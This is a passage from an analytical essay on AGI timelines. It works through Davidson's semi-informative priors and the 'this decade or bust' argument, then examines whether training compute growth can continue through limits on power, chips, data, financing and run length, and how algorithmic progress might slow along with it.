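The simplest answer uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely at the outset. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before the record began. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

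The rule makes no sense at the start of the record. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that, under the rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Those odds are far too high for a hugely ambitious research project. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It drops to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

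Davidson keeps the constant but unknown chance and lets the forecaster decide how hard the task looked at the beginning. He describes beliefs about the chance with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 that includes Laplace's flat line. The number of trials up to the first success then has what statisticians call a beta-geometric distribution. Suppose the observer starts with one imaginary success, as Davidson prefers, and F imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of failing again is (n + F)/(n + F + 1). When these chances are multiplied together for the next m trials, almost everything cancels, and the probability of at least one success is

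m / (m + n + F)

Laplace's rule sets F to 1, and Gott's rule is the same formula with F set to 0, so the Copernican objection and the argument from base rates are closely related. F is also roughly the number of trials the observer initially thought would give an even chance of success.

Davidson chose a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which makes F 299. He based it on several comparisons, all of which he considers weak. Eleven successful scientific and technological efforts took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures. Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of solving a notable open conjecture each year. Technologies that transform work and society arrive too rarely to justify a chance much above 1 in 130. With F at 299, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(16 + 64 + 299), or 4.2%.

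In this calculation, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who started out thinking that AGI might take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. A forecaster can put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% only if they believed in 1956 that it would probably take more than a thousand years.

The starting date also matters less than one might expect. A critic could start the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year equally would then reduce the estimated chance of AGI to 0.2%, but this treats a year of Bronze Age farming as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by economic growth, the estimate rose to 2.7%.

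### Years, researchers or compute

So far each trial has been a year. Davidson also counted trials in research effort or compute, and he converted his guess of about 299 years to those scales in two steps.

Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, it doubles roughly 18 times in 299 years, so 18 doublings of research becomes the new F. But AI research has been growing by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so it doubles much faster. To convert research into compute, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about 5.5 doublings. Total research effort roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. Eighteen doublings of research then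 correspond to about 27 OOMs of compute, starting from what a dollar could buy in 1956.

| What counts as a trial | Used up by 2020 (n) | Expected by 2036 (m) | Even chance at the outset (F) | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 years | 16 years | 299 years | 4% |
| Research effort | 9.6 doublings | 2.4 doublings | 18 doublings | 8% |
| Compute, with a $100 million training run by 2036 | 17.7 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs | 27 OOMs | 7% |
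| Compute, with a $100 billion training run by 2036 | 17.7 OOMs | 6.3 OOMs | 27 OOMs | 13% |

The observer's ignorance is the same in every row, and only the growth of the input differs.

The last two rows average about 10%. Davidson's overall figure for compute is 15% because he gave equal weight to three other versions, based on biology. In one of them, counting starts at 10²¹ operations (two weeks of a human brain) and the chance of AGI reaches 50% at 10⁴¹ (the whole of evolution). Almost none of the failures since 1956 count against AGI in that version, so it gives 18%. For his final estimate, Davidson put an initial weight of 30% on each of the three scales and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036.

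### Who has the burden of proof?

Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report. He used the report to answer people who find forecasts of transformative AI too wild to take seriously. He thinks this reaction usually has a respectable basis, because the claim is very unlikely on some simple view, as when a founder says their start-up will be the next Google. The sensible response is to work out how unlikely the claim is on that view, and then ask whether the evidence is strong enough to outweigh that.

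Karnofsky did this for his claim of a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. Simply counting centuries gives a starting probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, or below 1 in 10 million if civilisation lasts for billions of years. He argues that the present is too unusual for this method. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable electronic computers are less than a century old. If a galaxy-wide civilisation begins in the next 1,000 centuries, each of them has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the century when it begins. He admits that the evidence must still raise that probability about a hundredfold to support his claim. For AGI itself, the difference between the starting probability and his estimate is much smaller, since Davidson's 8% by 2036 isn't far from Karnofsky's somewhat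 more than 10%.

In an email that Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky described Davidson's report as mainly a way of "rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". The report works for that purpose, but Karnofsky was defending forecasts for this century, not this decade. He thought it reasonable to object that the world economy doesn't change as fast as transformative AI would require, and wrote that this objection made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier.

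Aschenbrenner defends the focus on this decade by replying that forecasters should be uncertain about orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of years. In a footnote in Situational Awareness, he also shifts the burden of proof. Algorithms have improved steadily for more than a decade, so he thinks the burden falls on anyone who expects those gains to stop suddenly. This supports his forecast for 2027 but not the "bust", which requires the gains to slow down.

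### Does counting in OOMs smuggle in the conclusion?

Philosophers have long known that spreading probability evenly gives different answers on different scales. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nobody knows anything else about them. If every length is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm. But such a cube has a volume of less than 1 cubic centimetre out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the chance is 12.5%.

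AGI forecasts have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose the largest training run is now about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is what Nesov thought a site due in 2026 could support, and that it keeps growing fourfold a year until the end of 2030. Gott's rule gives AGI a 5% chance by then if we measure in years, and about 10% if we measure in OOMs since 1956. If we measure in single operations, the chance is 99.6%, because the largest run at the end of 2030 would be 256 times the size of today's. An objector who insists on years is choosing a scale, as Aschenbrenner did, and complete ignorance provides no reason to prefer either choice.

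Knowing what drives progress can settle the choice of scale. Time is at best a stand-in for the work people do as it passes, and a poor one when the amount of work per year changes a lot, which favours a scale based on inputs. Counting in OOMs rather than single operations also assumes, as Davidson does, that each doubling brings similar progress. The trend that Whitfill and colleagues found in time horizons is some evidence for that. OOMs are therefore a better choice than years, provided that progress depends on compute.

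That choice still gives less than many supporters of the argument want. Here is Davidson's formula again, restarted in December 2026 with the same compute assumptions.

| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% |
| Research effort | 2% |
| Compute, counted from 1956 | 5% |
| Compute, counted from 10²¹ operations | 8% |

Counting in OOMs makes AGI this decade four to eight times as likely as counting in years does, but still not likely. Forecasters who give this decade 30% or more must be relying on something else, such as a belief that today's systems are already close. Davidson deliberately left out such evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Now that Anthropic's staff report a fourfold boost to their coding from AI, the omission is more likely to make them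 too low.

A forecaster who can't decide between years, research and compute as the scale can give each equal weight. In this calculation, the yearly chance of AGI then falls by a little under half when compute growth slows to a quarter of its present pace and research keeps growing as before. The chance still drops, as in the "this decade or bust" argument, but much less sharply.

### Could earlier decades have made the same argument?

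Computers improved quickly throughout the twentieth century, and people based AI forecasts on that progress. Armstrong and Sotala describe a category of "Moore's law hence AI" predictions, in which AI arrives when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. But these forecasters were predicting when a steady trend would reach a threshold. Steady growth adds as many orders of magnitude in one decade as in the next, so they had no reason to think AI would take much longer if it didn't arrive in the predicted decade.

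By Davidson's figures, the 2020s are about twice as likely to produce AGI as the 2010s were. Compute grew by 17.7 OOMs between 1956 and 2020, or about 2.8 per decade, whereas fourfold growth every year adds 6 per decade. If compute is counted from 1956 and past growth is assumed to have been steady at the 2.8 average, the chance of AGI is 9% for the first ten years of AI research and 6% for the 2010s. For the 2020s, seen from 2020, it is 13%.

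Two earlier groups could have made the argument in good faith. In 2018 a forecaster could have pointed out that budgets for the largest training runs had been growing more than tenfold every two years since 2012, and that this couldn't last. Had budgets kept growing at that rate from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020, they would have reached $100 billion by about 2029. This forecaster would have been describing an earlier stage of the same burst, with much the same deadline.

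The founders of the field are a more awkward case. Total research effort multiplies very quickly when a field is new, so an optimist in 1960 could have said that the coming decade would contain far more of it than all previous history, and that such growth must soon slow. Both claims would have been true, but AGI did not arrive. The optimist's mistake would have been to go from "more likely than in other decades" to "likely". A forecaster who gives AGI a 13% chance of arriving in a particular decade should expect it not to arrive about seven times out of eight, so its absence in the 1960s is weak evidence against the reasoning, though better evidence against the confidence of Simon and Minsky.

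### A burst of inputs without success

Researchers can put exceptional resources into a problem for a decade and still not solve it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which money and hard work can get done, and "insight", which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting how long grind takes but bad at predicting insight. Forecasters who argue from growing compute treat AGI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that these forecasters often don't show that AGI can be built without new insight.

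The sceptic Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, thinks that insight is what is missing. In his view a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and humans have so far found only a few. He asks why success on more and more tasks should lead to success on truly new ones, since current models learn from far more data than people do and form few concepts of their own. Abram, his opponent in the debate, agrees that models do badly at truly novel work but expects developers to get round the obstacles. They have already changed their methods twice, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason through problems with checkable answers. They can also try again if an attempt at a more capable system fails.

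Needing several separate breakthroughs doesn't necessarily lower the near-term odds of AGI. Davidson tested this using calendar years, keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with a single breakthrough, 5.4% with two independent ones, and 6.9% with a hundred. When many things have to go right, early success is very unlikely, so more of the probability falls in later decades, and by 2020 the field was old enough for this to raise the odds. But the calculation assumes only that at least one breakthrough is still missing. Someone who believes, as Tsvi does, that many are missing should give AGI a lower probability this decade, however much compute becomes available.

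## How long can training compute keep growing at its present pace?

The case for "this decade or bust" depends on what drives the growth in compute and how long each driver can last. The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

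This measurement is more reliable for the early years than for the last two. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025, and the largest training run it has recorded is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evidence on money and data centres is more recent, so judgements about the next few years have to rely on it.

### What the growth consists of

The compute in a training run depends on how much the developer spends on hardware, how much computation each dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. Computation per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but unevenly. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by these two rates implies that spending on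 hardware has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 2.4-fold | 0.38 | 54% |
| Computation per dollar | 1.49-fold | 0.17 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold | 0.15 | 21% |

Only the growth in the middle row can continue for long without ever-larger budgets. If spending on hardware grew by 2% a year, like the economy, and training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, roughly a quarter of the present pace measured in orders of magnitude.

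### Nesov's calculation

Nesov reached a similar result in *Slowdown After 2028* by following the largest training systems from one generation to the next.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Operations in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
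| 2028, on trend | – | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030, on trend | – | $770 billion | – |

Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Nesov leaves out the lengthening of training runs. Multiplying by 1.4 a year to include it gives growth in training compute of about 5-fold a year, which agrees well with Epoch AI's figure.

The cost of a system rises 2.35-fold a year. Nesov considers $140 billion in 2028 "borderline plausible", but he doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as computation per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. The systems of 2028 would be about 2,000 times as fast as those of 2022. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take about 22 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), which is how he arrives at 2050. At Epoch AI's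 more recent rate of 1.49, it would take 19 years.

One commenter on the post estimated the growth of training compute from chips instead of dollars. In this estimate, chips do more per square millimetre of silicon (1.35-fold a year), factories make more AI chips (1.65-fold), and each training run uses a larger share of them (1.5-fold). Together, these multiply training compute about 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure. The share used by each run has to stop growing eventually, and production growth slows once AI has taken over the spare capacity in the most advanced factories. The commenter's long-run estimate is 1.3-fold a year for production and 1.2-fold for performance per square millimetre, or 1.56-fold together. At that rate, a second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

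The commenter also thought that chip makers' profit margins would shrink when demand stopped growing so fast. Nesov replied that these margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a system, so removing them would save less than three years out of 22. If prices fell before 2030, the difference between the fast and slow periods would be greater, because more of the growth would happen in the fast one. He did raise his estimate of later growth to about 1.55-fold a year by allowing budgets to grow by 10% a year after 2028, so the level he had expected in 2050 would be reached in 2045. He doesn't expect smooth growth, though. In his scenario, many AI companies fail in the early 2030s and investment later recovers from a lower level.

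### How the forecast looks in 2026

The system in Nesov's forecast for 2026 was OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had reached half of that by May 2026 and would reach the equivalent of 1.0 million chips in November. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is already larger, at 1.5 million. So the first part of the forecast has held up well.

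The 2028 system looks harder to build on time. It would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI knows of for early 2028, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million that January. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, a site four times the size of Hyperion would have to be under construction now to open by the end of 2028.

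A developer could instead spread the run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so $140 billion would pay for 3.7 gigawatts. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts available during 2027, though it needs much of that to serve customers.

### The case for growth until 2030

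*AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concludes that training compute can probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest training run would then use about 10²⁹ operations, on hardware costing about $200 billion and drawing about 10 gigawatts. The report extends the current trend and finds no compelling reason in investment, data, chips or power for it to break earlier. The main uncertainties it identifies are investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or electricity.

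Epoch AI's figure for 2030 is compatible with Nesov's forecast, though the two seem to disagree. The figure, 10²⁹ operations, is twice what Nesov thought possible for a 2028 system. Two more years of cheaper computation would double the output of a $140 billion system, so developers could reach 10²⁹ in 2030 even if their budgets stopped growing in 2028. The forecasts also have different starting points. If a developer has already used the 4 × 10²⁷ operations that Nesov thought possible this year, compute has to grow only 2.2-fold a year to reach Epoch AI's figure. Reaching 10²⁹ by 2030 would therefore not show that the present pace had lasted until then.

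### When training runs become too long

A developer can get more compute from the same machines by running them for longer. But the chips and methods go out of date during a long run, and a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake the developer.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and keeps the same chips and algorithms for the whole run. Starting L years before the deadline gives L years of training with technology that is L years old. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute is proportional to

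L · e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and computation per dollar 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

This matches Epoch AI's central estimate, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a limit of one year instead, which moves the date to March 2029. It estimates that growth in training compute would then fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year, unless developers added hardware faster.

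The limit also depends on how fast the field progresses. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, the best length for a training run would rise to about 12 months, so slower research would justify longer runs and reduce the fall in compute growth. If AI sped up research enough to make algorithms improve sixfold a year, the best length would drop below six months. Developers can also add new chips during a run, which weakens the assumption behind the formula.

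In the breakdown above, growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, or from 0.70 to 0.55 OOMs, once training runs stop getting longer. Aschenbrenner doesn't include longer runs among his one-time gains, but they may be the first gain to run out.

### Power

The largest AI data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that pace, one site would reach 10 gigawatts in late 2029, which is as much power as Epoch AI expects a 2030 training run to need. Few power plants generate that much, but developers can avoid waiting for the grid by installing gas turbines or solar panels with batteries, and they can divide a run between regions.

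Public opposition may be harder to overcome than engineering problems. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

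These votes won't stop most of the sites due to open in the next year, because construction has already begun. They matter more for sites due in 2029 and 2030, whose locations developers haven't chosen yet. Developers can look for other towns or go abroad. A site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, for example, should reach the computing power of 2 million H100s by January 2028. Local opposition seems more likely to delay the build-out and raise its cost than to end it, unless it leads to state or national restrictions.

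### Chips

The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of Google's TPU chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

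The hardware used for the largest training run can grow faster than the world's total supply for a while because one run uses only a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power. If the hardware for the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, the run's share will take more than six years to reach 25%.

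AI companies also need chips for experiments and customers, so their total share of the world's AI compute is a tighter limit. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of that compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's had been growing threefold. If both companies kept growing faster than the world by that margin, their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

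The industry could respond by building more chip factories, but this takes a long time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the following estimates.

| What the developer needs | Spending on compute | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
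| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A company that decided today to build an advanced chip factory would get chips from it in about 2031 at the earliest. The chip supply in 2030 will therefore come from existing factories, upgrades to them, and new ones already under way.

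Epoch AI's researchers argue that investors will want to see the return on one stage before paying for the next, and that this wait grows by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute. They expect this to delay the point when one company first has a trillion dollars' worth of compute from about 2030 to about 2035. So far, spending has not shown the slowdown they predicted. They projected that OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies have evidently been willing to order the next stage before they know the return on the last one.

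### Data

More compute is useful only if developers have enough data to train on. A training run takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word that the model reads). If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the data they need grows with the square root of compute.

Nesov applied this to sparse models, which activate only part of the network for each token and need more data for a given amount of compute. He assumed 240 tokens for each active parameter. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would then need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, many of them of poor quality. Developers can repeat their data about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit. They could therefore probably meet the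 first requirement, but the second would require repeating even 100 trillion good tokens 14 times.

Epoch AI also expects developers to run short of human-written text before 2030, but doesn't think this will stop the growth in compute. Pictures, video and sound might increase the supply of training data tenfold. Models can also generate their own training data, especially for problems whose answers can be checked. The Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human data to train its R1 model to reason, and the model produced trillions of tokens from them.

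In 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that this kind of training would keep improving models as developers scaled it up. Later evidence favours Epoch AI's view. Its index of AI capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to change how developers use their compute than to stop them buying it.

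### Investors

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January. Microsoft cut its own plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

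These companies can no longer pay for such growth out of the cash from their operations. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending at the same four companies and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year, and cash from operations by 23%. On these trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that it had already done so in the second. All five still make a profit, because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But to keep increasing their spending, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has already raised $85 billion from shareholders, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

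Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the programme. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the sale of the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. Lenders asked for 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip loan, which Broadcom guarantees, and 8.5% on the part with no guarantee, which is also repaid last. They were lending against future revenue, so this financing works only while they expect that revenue to arrive.

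By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Customers wanted more computation than the industry could supply, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while supply was growing three- to fourfold. OpenAI's more recent figures are less encouraging. Its annualised revenue doubled from $25 billion in February to about $50 billion at the end of November, but by then it had hardly changed for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry, though lenders will want an explanation if revenue stays flat.

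Strong demand may not be enough to sustain the present pace. You points out that once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth in their compute would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Investment would have to rise from his rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. He thinks this could happen only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

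### Why nobody can fix the end date

The date depends on revenue, and revenue depends on how useful AI turns out to be. Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2026 and is willing to spend a fifth of that each year on its largest training system. If it pays for the system over five years, as Anthropic does with its leased chips, it can afford one that costs about as much as a year's revenue (ignoring interest). The system it wants costs $25 billion now, and that cost multiplies by 2.35 each year, as in Nesov's calculation.

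| Revenue growth per year | When the company can no longer keep up | Growth in the system's compute after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | Autumn 2027 | 1.4-fold a year |
| 50% | Mid-2028 | 2.1-fold a year |
| 100% | Spring 2031 | 2.8-fold a year |
| 135% or more | Never, for financial reasons | 3.3-fold a year or more |

The example is crude, because Google and Meta can pay for AI with their advertising income and investors may pay in advance for revenue they expect later. But it shows that disappointing revenue makes the slowdown start sooner and go deeper. A company whose revenue doubles each year keeps the old pace into the 2030s and then slows only modestly.

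Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses three scenarios for the cost of the largest cluster in 2030. If AI disappoints, investment levels off at about $30 billion. If the current trend continues, it reaches $200 billion, and in a boom, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, it reaches $1 trillion. The lowest scenario already looks out of date, because a one-gigawatt site costs more than $30 billion today, although this price includes the buildings, and developers are building larger sites. The highest budget would buy about 33 times as much hardware as the lowest, a difference of 1.5 OOMs, or about two years of growth at the present pace.

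### A sharp break or a gradual one?

The sources of growth will probably run out at different times. Training runs may stop getting longer around 2027, while hardware budgets could keep growing at their present pace until 2028 or into the 2030s. In Epoch AI's on-trend scenario, budgets still grow by 20% a year after 2030.

| What is still growing | Training compute per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
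| Budgets, computation per dollar and run length, as now | 5-fold | 0.70 |
| Budgets and computation per dollar, as now | 3.6-fold | 0.55 |
| Budgets by 50% a year, computation per dollar as now | 2.2-fold | 0.35 |
| Budgets by 20% a year, computation per dollar as now | 1.8-fold | 0.25 |
| Computation per dollar only | 1.5-fold | 0.17 |

If growth in training compute slows through the rates in this table over several years, the yearly odds of AGI should start to fall before 2030 and still be falling a few years later.

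Even if spending suddenly stopped growing, growth in compute would slow only gradually. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that 60% of it is less than a year old, and then investment stays flat. If the same money buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, the next year's purchases still add 89% to the stock. The stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, if nobody scraps old chips. For the same reason, You sees no cause to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

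A crash in AI investment is the main way growth could slow abruptly. If lenders lost faith in AI revenue, companies that depend on loans would have to cut their chip orders within months, and suppliers would cancel new factories. But the chips already in place would keep working. If investment halved and stayed at that level, the world's stock of compute would still grow by about 45% a year, although developers might be much less willing to devote it to one enormous training run.

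## Will algorithmic progress slow when compute does, or will AI speed it up?

Better algorithms account for almost half of the growth in effective compute. If they kept improving at the present rate after compute growth slowed, the "bust" would be fairly mild. It would be steep only if algorithmic progress slowed too. Whether that happens depends on how much researchers need a growing supply of compute and how much of their work AI can take over.

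### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure the benefit of a better training method as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations has a gain of 10. In 2024, Ho and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. More recent estimates are higher but very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain at four- to fivefold, with confidence intervals from one- or twofold to tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold from time horizons, with an interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

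All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They swapped out one modern component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they should have made the transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM (the older type of network that transformers replaced), but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

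Unlike the smaller changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a larger advantage at higher accuracy. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, and could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers supplied 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data supplied another 3.7-fold. Those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both are worth more to developers with more compute. A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 but never increased its compute would have missed most of the benefit.

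If this is right, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute, and it will slow when that growth does, even if researchers remain just as inventive. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows each year as compute budgets rise, but this source of progress disappears when the baseline is another transformer. Forecasters care about progress beyond today's methods, so a rate that includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers may be too high for them.

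The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers many orders of magnitude. The extrapolation also leaves out the training that has since taught models to reason. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the general point. The most valuable advances it covers tend to depend on compute, and in a small model they had no effect or made it slightly worse. All of them changed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates the words in a text to one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the same possibility, but its data were too sparse to test it.

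### From experiments to longer tasks

Researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, turns this into a forecast. The model starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A · C)

Y is the length of task that a model completes half the time, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. The other equation describes how researchers improve A:

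dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise it and past progress lowers it. It can stay constant only if the two effects cancel out, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

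If experimental compute stops growing, researchers can still run as many experiments as before, but each new gain is harder to find, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency gradually falls towards zero.

Now let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at s times the combined growth of C and A. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, which grows at a rate g, the result is

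growth of Y = s · (1 + λ/β) · g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon in this model. Whitfill and colleagues infer that s is constant from the historical record. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, and if s had been drifting, at least one of those rates would have changed.

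The straight-line fits for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families test this directly, using 30 data points that cover about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The largest models fell a little below the line, possibly because Llama's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, which left the big ones short of data. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

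The fit is good, but it supports only the first equation. The algorithms never change within each family, so the test can't show whether experimental compute drives research. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does.

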